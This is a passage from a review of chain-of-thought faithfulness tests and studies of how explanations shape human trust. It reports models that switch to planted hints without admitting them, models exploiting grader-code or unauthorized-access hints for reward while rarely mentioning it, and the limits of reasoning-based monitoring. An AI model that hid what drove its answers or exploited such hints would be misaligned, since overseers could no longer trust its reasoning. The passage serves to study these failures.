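Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts towards certain answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by using a positional pattern in the worked examples. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the cause.

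*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The six hints were an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, code from the automatic grader, and an answer from unauthorized access. Young reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer. With further training that rewarded only correct answers, models mentioned hints modestly more often before the rate levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

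*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by James Chua and Owain Evans, reports that seven non-reasoning language models rarely mentioned the cue. Reasoning models from Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek mentioned it more often, though how often varied widely between cues.

In early 2026, Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions from two standard benchmarks and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding the visual-pattern hint, which is hard to judge from the text, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with this rate.

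DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8 percent in the later one, so the jump from 25 or 39 percent to 70 percent isn't good evidence of a rise within a year. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted more as an admission. Comparisons within the 2026 study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B, so newer models from these two families seem to report hints more often. The study doesn't cover proprietary models.

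Evaluators also need to know which text a score refers to. A reasoning model writes a long draft, which the user may never see, and then a final answer. With a rough keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of drafts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young thinks the models are suppressing the information, although final answers that are too short to include reasons would produce the same gap. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the hints mentioned in the draft.

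### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The share of texts that count as admitting the hint depends on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 texts to three automatic judges. A list of 38 word patterns, which looked for phrases such as "professor suggested", classified 74.4 percent as faithful. When a panel of three language models also read the texts that matched no pattern, the score rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked to decide whether each text relied on the hint as a reason, classified 69.7 percent as faithful.

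| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model said so earlier | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. In a typical text, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it will analyze the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrived at B. Word-pattern matching classifies this as an admission, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

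Young considers both readings defensible. A mention of the hint may be enough for someone scanning the reasoning for signs of outside influence. The stricter reading seems better as a test of faithfulness, because in all of these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint. Reasoning that names the professor but attributes the answer to an independent analysis is therefore probably wrong about why the answer changed.

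The choice of judge also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their judge, another language model, against their own labels. The judge agreed with the labels on 80 percent of texts, but only 36 percent of the texts it marked as admitting the hint actually did, and it found only 31 percent of the real admissions. If these figures come from one sample, about 16 percent of the texts admitted the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the labels slightly more often. An evaluator should ask for the error rates on admissions as well as the overall agreement.

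### What an omission shows

Even with a perfect judge, researchers would disagree about what a low score means. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They want researchers to verify the reasoning before relying on it as an explanation, and to report how they verified it.

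Zaman and Srivastava object to treating failure to mention a hint as proof of unfaithfulness. Written reasoning has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences, so an omitted hint may only mean that the text is incomplete. They do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

They are right that omission alone can't be the fault, since every short text omits almost everything. The hint test therefore needs a stated rule about which factors a text must report. One reasonable rule is that a text must report a factor if changing it would change the answer and knowing about it would change how a reader judges the answer. The rules of English grammar meet the first condition but not the second. A hint that moved the model to a wrong answer meets both, as postal code does for the refused loan. Relevance to the reader's question also determines which variables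 belong in an abstraction.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a rule of this kind, by giving some factors priority over others, turns the test into a measure of plausibility. That would be true if evaluators chose a factor because it sounded like a good reason, but here a measurement shows that the factor they chose changed the answer. The objection does apply to training models to pass the test, because a model could learn to report planted hints and still leave out the influences that matter in real use.

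Written reasoning that leaves out the hint can also give a false account of how the model got its answer, not just an incomplete one. Suppose the text claims that a calculation gives B, but the same model gets C when it does the calculation without the hint. The text then misstates why the model answered B.

Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each hinted question 128 times to distinguish incomplete texts from unfaithful ones. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 percent for 16 texts from the small model Gemma-3-4b. They take this as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning on every run but appears in the text only sometimes.

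The evidence for that is weak. If each text had an independent 13 percent chance of admitting the hint, 16 texts would include at least one admission 89 percent of the time, but a user normally sees only one text. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curves stayed nearly flat for two other hints, an answer key in the metadata and black squares marking an option. But the curves would also stay flat if the chance per text were close to zero.

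Their better evidence comes from mixing the two runs. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, and let x with a subscript h be the question with the hint and c with a subscript h the reasoning that follows. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the written reasoning than directly.

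Zaman and Srivastava applied this to texts that never mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The metadata hint mostly affected the answer directly, while the black squares mostly affected it through the text. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, the text written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

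These results are some evidence that the reasoning isn't always written to justify an answer already fixed, but they don't show that the reasoning is faithful. An argument for B can push the answer towards B even if it leaves out what led the model to make that argument.

### The text as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how the text a model writes can be essential to its answer without describing how the model reached that answer. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard in each interval. The person would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

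A language model works under a similar constraint. If S is the text so far and M is one run of the network, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Nothing passes from one step to the next except the text, because the network can recompute all its internal values from it. (Models do store some of these values to save time.) Levy and colleagues therefore regard the tokens as the state of a computation, which serves the next step and need not record the previous ones.

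Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but the list doesn't contain the rule for combining them. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This program works just as well, but anyone who doesn't know about the added 10 will misread the numbers.

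The example also shows a limit of experiments that edit the text. Changing the 5 in the first list to a 6 changes the last number from 42 to 44, and changing the 15 in the second list to a 16 changes the last number from 52 to 54. Both edits prove that the program uses the edited number, but they don't show that only the first list means what it appears to mean.

Language models could use such codes, but that doesn't show that they normally do. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models wrote irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly, but researchers had trained those models to do so. They leave open whether learning from huge amounts of ordinary language inclines models to use words in their ordinary sense. If it does, the reasoning would be informative to readers as well as useful to the model. Their unqualified claim that the text is not a faithful explanation also seems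 too strong, because hint tests give very different scores for different models.

Barez and colleagues want to keep written reasoning for the narrower purposes of communication and monitoring. Young describes a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, that reasoning can be useful for monitoring without mirroring the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behavior a monitor is looking for. A plan to cheat is worth acting on if it appears in the text, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating, because models often don't mention the hints they use.

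### Measures that disagree

Researchers have developed several other tests of written reasoning. Most of them change the text or the model and check what happens to the answer.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a hint to the question | The text admits it |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Early answer | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes |
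| Added mistake | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget what a step relies on | The answer changes |

A text that names the professor but has no effect on the answer can pass the hint test and fail the filler test, while a text that argues persuasively for B without naming him can do the reverse. Zaman and Srivastava found many texts that failed the hint test but passed another test. In their small models, at least 80 percent of texts failed the hint test. Of these, more than 20 percent passed the filler test in many settings, and up to 60 percent did in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the hint-test failures that could be assessed with the unlearning test passed it. The filler test was more favorable than the unlearning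 test for Gemma-3-4b, so these two tests also disagree with each other.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a new measure with existing ones on the same model and questions. The rank correlation was about 0.10 with tests that edit the text, 0.25 with the unlearning test and 0.30 with a measure based on circuit tracing. The paper presents these low values as confirmation that the new measure captures something the others miss. But a measure that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the others, so an evaluator cannot use low correlations to decide which measure to trust. The comparison also covered only one model and one dataset.

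*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three ways of scoring the same intervention. This suggests that the larger disagreements between tests come from what the evaluator changes rather than from the scoring formula.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to do better on one test also improves its scores on others. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and left out the hint test because its scores depend on how researchers identify an admission. Training for one of the four tests that edit the text improved scores on another of the four in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training for the unlearning test improved scores more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. These covered the same four tests and a fifth that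 edits nothing and checks whether the same words in the question drive both the reasoning and the answer. The gains were small, averaging 0.02 or less on scales at most two points wide. Even when training for one test improves scores on another, the two tests may rank the same texts differently.

The clearest conflict was between the added-mistake test and the paraphrase test. Training a model to react to mistakes lowered its paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistake test rewards a model for reacting to any change in the text, while the paraphrase test rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes. An answer should depend on what the reasoning says, not how it is phrased, so evaluators should also check a model's paraphrase score when its mistake score improves.

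## Measuring the trust an explanation produces

These tests compare written reasoning with the model that wrote it, without involving a reader, so they can't predict whether a student who reads that the acid is weak will accept answer C, or whether accepting it would be a mistake. To find that out, researchers have to show explanations to people. They can ask people how much they trust the system, count how often people accept its answers, or check whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

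### Asking people

The easiest method is a rating scale. Participants read an answer with its explanation and rate, often from 1 to 7, how much they trust the system or how sure they are of the answer. The workers in the Grad-CAM study similarly rated which of two networks seemed more reliable.

Ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, and people can find an explanation of a wrong answer just as convincing as one of a right answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States factual questions with two possible answers, each with a response from a fictional language model called Theta. When the response contained an explanation but no sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They were slightly more confident in their own final answer when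 Theta was wrong (5.47) than when it was right (5.26).

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, object to such ratings for a different reason. By their definition, a person trusts a system only if they accept some risk by depending on it. A loan officer who approves an applicant because of a credit score accepts a risk, since the applicant may default. Someone who rates a system on questions they could easily answer themselves risks nothing, so the rating doesn't measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues assessed seven datasets from a benchmark for explanations of language models by how much effort each task takes and whether a mistake could harm anyone. Only two or three involved enough effort and potential harm for a study of trust.

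### Counting agreement

Agreement is the share of the system's answers that people accept or adopt as their own. It measures what people do, but high agreement is a good sign only if the system is usually right.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested explanations on three datasets, pairing people with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations only made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI teams. If a person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, anything that persuades the person to accept the AI's recommendations more often will raise their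 score, even an explanation with no useful content.

People may also agree with a system because they already held the same view. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people would have guessed. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2 percent of its wrong answers and 67.2 percent of its right ones. Some of that agreement probably had little to do with trust in Theta.

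### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A study that includes wrong answers on purpose can measure appropriate trust. It needs two rates: the share of right answers that people accept, r, and the share of wrong answers that they accept, w. If q is the share of all answers that are wrong, false trust is

$$F = \frac{q\,w}{q\,w + (1-q)\,r}$$

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For someone who accepts every answer, it equals q, the share of all answers that are wrong, so it is 50 percent when half the answers are wrong.

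False trust doesn't count the right answers that people reject. Someone who accepts only one answer has a false trust of zero if that answer is right, even if they reject every other right answer. False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers, as long as their acceptance of right answers rises faster. An evaluator should therefore ask for r and w as well as F.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an early study of image explanations, tested four methods, including Grad-CAM, with 950 online workers. When participants saw one prediction from a bird classifier with its Grad-CAM explanation, they believed 72.4 percent of the right predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. Across all methods and image sets, participants found about 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

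In a harder task, people saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and chose the right one about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on birds, they chose correctly in 71.2 percent of cases where the network was right but only 26.4 percent where it was wrong, which is close to guessing. The heatmaps were therefore least useful for catching the network's errors. However, HIVE had no condition without explanations, because the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes to keep people from using their own knowledge, and without explanations people would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore shows that people believed many wrong predictions, but it does not show that the explanations caused them to.

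### When trust is warranted

A user's trust can match a model's quality by coincidence. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts whatever looks professional will often be right. But if a company replaced its model with a worse one and kept the interface, the user would trust it just as much.

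They call trust warranted if the system's ability to do what the user relies on it for is what causes the trust. Their test has three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real quality, for example by handicapping it or improving its predictions.
3. Measure trust again.

The size of a change in trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. The same applies to distrust, so an explanation that leads people to abandon a bad system has succeeded.

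The test has to specify what the user trusts the system to do, which the researchers call a contract. The loan officer relies on the network to predict who will repay, and an applicant relies on it not to discriminate. A network can meet one of these contracts without meeting the other. An explanation can make a poor model useful for a particular contract. If a model is right only half the time but an explanation shows which groups of cases it gets right, a user can trust it on those cases.

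A study with both right and wrong answers applies a small version of this test to every question. The difference r − w measures how much acceptance changes when an answer goes from wrong to right. A large difference doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional heatmaps of content words and punctuation would easily produce one.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

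*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the most direct test of written reasoning so far. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

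The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only R1's answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a different model's summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote after receiving the problem and R1's answer. The fifth saw V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong.

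Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for all participants, and the rest were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants received three dollars in base pay and a bonus of up to two dollars, which fell by 25 cents for each answer they misjudged.

With traces, people accepted 75.0 percent of the right answers and 54.0 percent of the wrong ones. Since half the answers were wrong, false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is 54.0/(75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9 percent. The last column gives the share of responses in which people found the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

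| What people saw | Right answers accepted (r) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | r − w | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | not asked |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

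These figures don't match the paper's summary. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" and write that both significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their table, false trust was lower in all four other conditions than with no explanation. People who saw traces accepted more right answers than people who saw none (75.0 percent compared with 60.4 percent), but practically the same share of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also write that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but traces did just as well when measured by the difference r − w.

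Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was high among participants who saw no explanation because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is probably true, but the researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known equally little. If those groups judged answers better, the explanations are the likely reason.

Part of the paper's warning holds up. People who read a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so traces did not help them catch errors. One-sided arguments are more worrying, because acceptance of wrong answers was 3.8 points higher with them than with no explanation. False trust still fell because acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6 points. A reader who saw only the false trust column would think that one-sided arguments made people safer.

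### How firm the differences are

The appendix compares each of the other conditions with the one in which people saw arguments for and against, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Two of the twelve comparisons of people's judgments reached the usual threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.05. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). A strict correction for twelve comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004, and neither result meets that threshold.

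Palod and colleagues never compare showing a trace with showing no explanation, although their main claim depends on that comparison. The reported rates allow a rough check, though they are consistent with 24 people, not 25, in the answer-only and two-sided conditions. People accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often with traces, and this difference has a p-value of about 0.03 if every response is treated as independent. Each person judged several answers, so the true uncertainty is larger. There is no sign of any effect on wrong answers. The study therefore gives weak evidence that traces help people recognize right answers, and no evidence that they increase false trust.

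### Helpful to whom?

The helpfulness ratings differ much more clearly. People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, and the full traces least helpful. The odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.8 times as high for one-sided arguments as for arguments for and against (p < 0.001). But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, following an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. It did not see R1's trace, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer.

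Asking people whether an explanation helped them understand the model therefore measures plausibility, even though it sounds like a question about faithfulness. The low rating for traces doesn't show that they are unfaithful. People may have rated them low because they are long, repetitive and full of second thoughts, which makes them hard to read.

People also accepted answers less critically when they rated the trace helpful. In those cases, they judged 86.7 percent of the answers to be correct, and 55.8 percent of their judgments were right. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they judged 35.6 percent of the answers to be correct, and 66.7 percent of their judgments were right. They may have taken a confusing trace as a sign that the answer was wrong.

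Participants who saw arguments for and against R1's answer accepted wrong answers least often, although these arguments don't claim to describe R1's computation. In the paper's example, a calculus problem that R1 solved correctly, the arguments against are mostly mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. Participants may have noticed that these objections were vaguer than the arguments in favor. General caution doesn't fully explain the result, because participants in this condition also accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer. They could judge R1's answers somewhat better without learning anything about how R1 had produced them.

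### Sources, contradictions and warnings

Kim and colleagues had far more participants than Palod and colleagues, and their design comes closer to the test for warranted trust. For each of 12 questions, ChatGPT wrote one response defending the right answer and one defending the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues randomized which response each participant saw and whether it included the explanation, links to sources, both or neither. They could therefore compare reactions to right and wrong answers on the same questions. In Palod and colleagues' study, the wrong answers belonged to different problems, which may have been harder, so people may have rejected some of them because the problem looked difficult.

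Each participant saw all eight kinds of response. The false trust column follows from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the work of Bansal and colleagues, although false trust fell slightly. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Only 27.9 percent of participants clicked on a source when the answer was wrong and had no explanation. If the whole 10-point drop in agreement with wrong answers came from people who clicked, just over a third of them must have changed their minds. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of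 that drop.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers did not introduce these contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

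An explanation can also be a direct statement of what is wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested such statements with retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Online workers compared two answers to the same question and chose the one they trusted more. One answer was based on relevant documents, and the other was deliberately weaker, either because it covered only part of the topic or because the model had written it without looking up documents. The workers then saw the pair again with an accurate note about each answer, for example that it had "no traceable origin".

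People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without these notes and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Notes linking each statement to a source caused 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages caused 23, and notes on missing topics caused 19.

The rise from 28 to 55 percent is large, but the notes came close to giving the workers the correct choice. Asking the same question again with only the notes added also invites people to change their answer. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The paper reports no significance test.

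More surprisingly, people still did not choose the better answer 45 percent of the time. Their comments suggest that they often preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some saw no need for sources on matters of opinion. When people are asked which of two answers they trust more, they can easily end up choosing the one they like more.

### Designing a trust study

A study designer first has to decide how many of the answers should be wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of them wrong, because false trust is hard to see when a model is nearly always right. If only 10 percent had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust with traces would have been 7.4 percent instead of 41.9. That sounds much safer, but people would still have accepted 54 percent of the errors. A study with so few errors would also need many more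 participants, since 25 people judging eight answers each would see only 20 wrong ones between them. A reasonable compromise is to make half the answers wrong and then recalculate false trust for the error rate expected in practice. But people who rarely meet an error may check less carefully, so their acceptance rates could differ from those in the study.

The participants should know about as much as the people who will use the system, so a bank studying how an explanation affects its loan officers should test loan officers. In the exam study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7 percent of answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9 percent with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80.0 and 63.6 percent. The groups are based on self-reports, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so these results don't establish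 that traces harm experts. Still, an average over both groups could hide opposite effects.

Participants also need something to lose, because trust as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define it requires risk. The 25-cent penalty in the exam study provides a small risk, whereas Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount. The penalty was the same for accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, but outside a study these mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than one who doubts a correct diagnosis and orders an unnecessary second test. The designer can set penalties that reflect this difference and tell participants what they are.

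Finally, the study needs a group that sees the answer without an explanation, and the analysis has to compare the other groups with it directly. Traces seem to mislead people about wrong answers when compared with arguments for and against, but they seem harmless when compared with no explanation. Asking participants for their own answer before they see the system's would also separate trust from prior agreement. The groups also have to be larger than the 25 people per condition that Palod and colleagues had. A study in which each person judges four wrong answers would need roughly 180 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent in the share of wrong answers accepted, even if all responses were independent.

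## Judging an explanation on both counts

The results of a faithfulness test and a trust study can combine in four ways. In the table below, "faithful" means faithful enough to support the claim that readers will rely on.

| | Trust goes up | Trust goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | Keep it, but check that the network deserves the trust | Ask people why. The network may have a real fault, or they may have misread the explanation |
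| Unfaithful explanation | Withdraw it, however popular it is | Replace it, and draw no conclusion about the network |

The table leaves out the quality of the network, which determines whether trust is appropriate. Suppose the bank truthfully tells its loan officers that postal code decides most cases. An officer who thinks nobody in the poor district repays will trust the network more after reading this. The explanation is faithful, but if many of those applicants would have repaid, the officer will now uphold more wrong refusals.

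A faithful explanation that lowers trust can be the most useful kind. If the Grad-CAM heatmaps for images of doctors and nurses were faithful, they are an example, because they gave the researchers good reason to distrust the network. An evaluator who graded explanations by the trust they produce would have counted the heatmaps as a failure.

A faithful explanation can also make people lose trust in a good network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how this could happen with a text classifier made of two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector could learn to determine the label itself and encode it in its selection, for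 example by picking words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another. The selection would look random to users, who would lose confidence in the label even if it was reasonable.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the selections of real classifiers could carry such a code by training another model to guess a classifier's label from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They accept that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

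An evaluator learns nothing about a network from distrust caused by an unfaithful explanation. If a heatmap is random speckle, people may well reject the network, but they would be right only by luck. The most dangerous combination is an unfaithful explanation that raises trust, and such explanations are not hard to produce.

### An explanation that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to produce a misleading explanation. They chose bail decisions, where a judge has to estimate whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime before trial. Their data included 37 facts on each of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009.

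They first asked 47 law students which of these facts a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. One of its rules labels African American men who pay no rent as risky. The classifier was right on 83 percent of new cases.

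Next, the researchers wrote three explanations of the classifier using a program that searches for short if-then rules. All three closely match the classifier's outputs, but they mention different facts. In the trust test, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

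| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Output agreement | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the facts students wanted | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

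Students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier after seeing the explanation in the last row as after seeing the classifier itself. Output agreement can't account for this, because it was similar for all the explanations and highest for the classifier's own rules, which almost nobody trusted. The reasons students wrote also centered on whether race and gender appeared. The effect occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

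The classifier's own rules are a perfectly faithful explanation that lowers trust, as it should by the students' own standards. The explanation with all four facts comes close to this because it reveals that the classifier uses race and gender, but it also names two facts that the classifier ignores. The explanation in the last row is unfaithful and raises trust, although many evaluators would take its 98.2 percent output agreement as a sign of quality.

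The exact ratio is unreliable because the groups were small. The percentages fit 1 of 11 students saying "yes" for the classifier and 8 of 9 for the misleading explanation, and one more "yes" in the first group would have cut the ratio to 4.9. The difference is still unlikely to be chance, since those counts give a p-value of about 0.001. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the participants domain experts, but all of them were students, and only 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions.

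The classifier was also a set of rules, not a neural network. The researchers needed a model that participants could read, to test whether people would trust it once they knew how it worked. Students who saw only an explanation did not know what kind of model it explained, so they would probably have reacted the same way to an explanation of a network. But the study doesn't show how easily someone could imitate a real network that closely without using race or gender.

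### Perfect agreement with the wrong feature

The imitation worked because other facts in the data carry information about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that agreement can be perfect in an extreme case. Suppose a model uses only the feature a and outputs its value, and the data also contain a feature d that always equals a. The rule "output the value of d" then agrees with the model on every case in the data, although the model never uses d.

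| a | d | Model's output | Rule's output | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

If people object to a but not to d, the rule will lead them to trust a model they would reject. More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the rule and the model differ only on cases that never occur.

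Exact copies are rare, so the researchers also give a bound for less extreme cases. Let L be the error of the best readable explanation when it may use any feature. Let ε with subscript R be the error of the best model that avoids the forbidden features, when it imitates the original. Let ε with subscript A be the extra error from also keeping the forbidden features out of a readable explanation of that substitute. There is then an explanation without forbidden features whose error is at most

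$$L + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

For example, if the first two errors are 1 percent each and the third is 0.5 percent, the bound is 3.5 percent. Someone could then write an explanation that never mentions the forbidden features and still agrees with the model on at least 96.5 percent of cases. The bound doesn't depend on the kind of model, so it also applies to neural networks.

An evaluator can detect the substitution by taking real cases, changing feature a while leaving feature d alone, and running the model again. For the bail classifier, it would be enough to change the recorded race and count how many labels change. The altered cases may be unlike the training data, as in a deletion test, but that matters less here. If the output changes, the model must use the feature, and a rule that omits it can't be a full account of the model.

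Letting users ask their own questions may also help. The program that generated the rules can answer questions such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races. The six students who had not taken part in the trust test explored the classifier this way, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and this protection only works for users who think to ask about race.

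### Why raters liked Guided Grad-CAM

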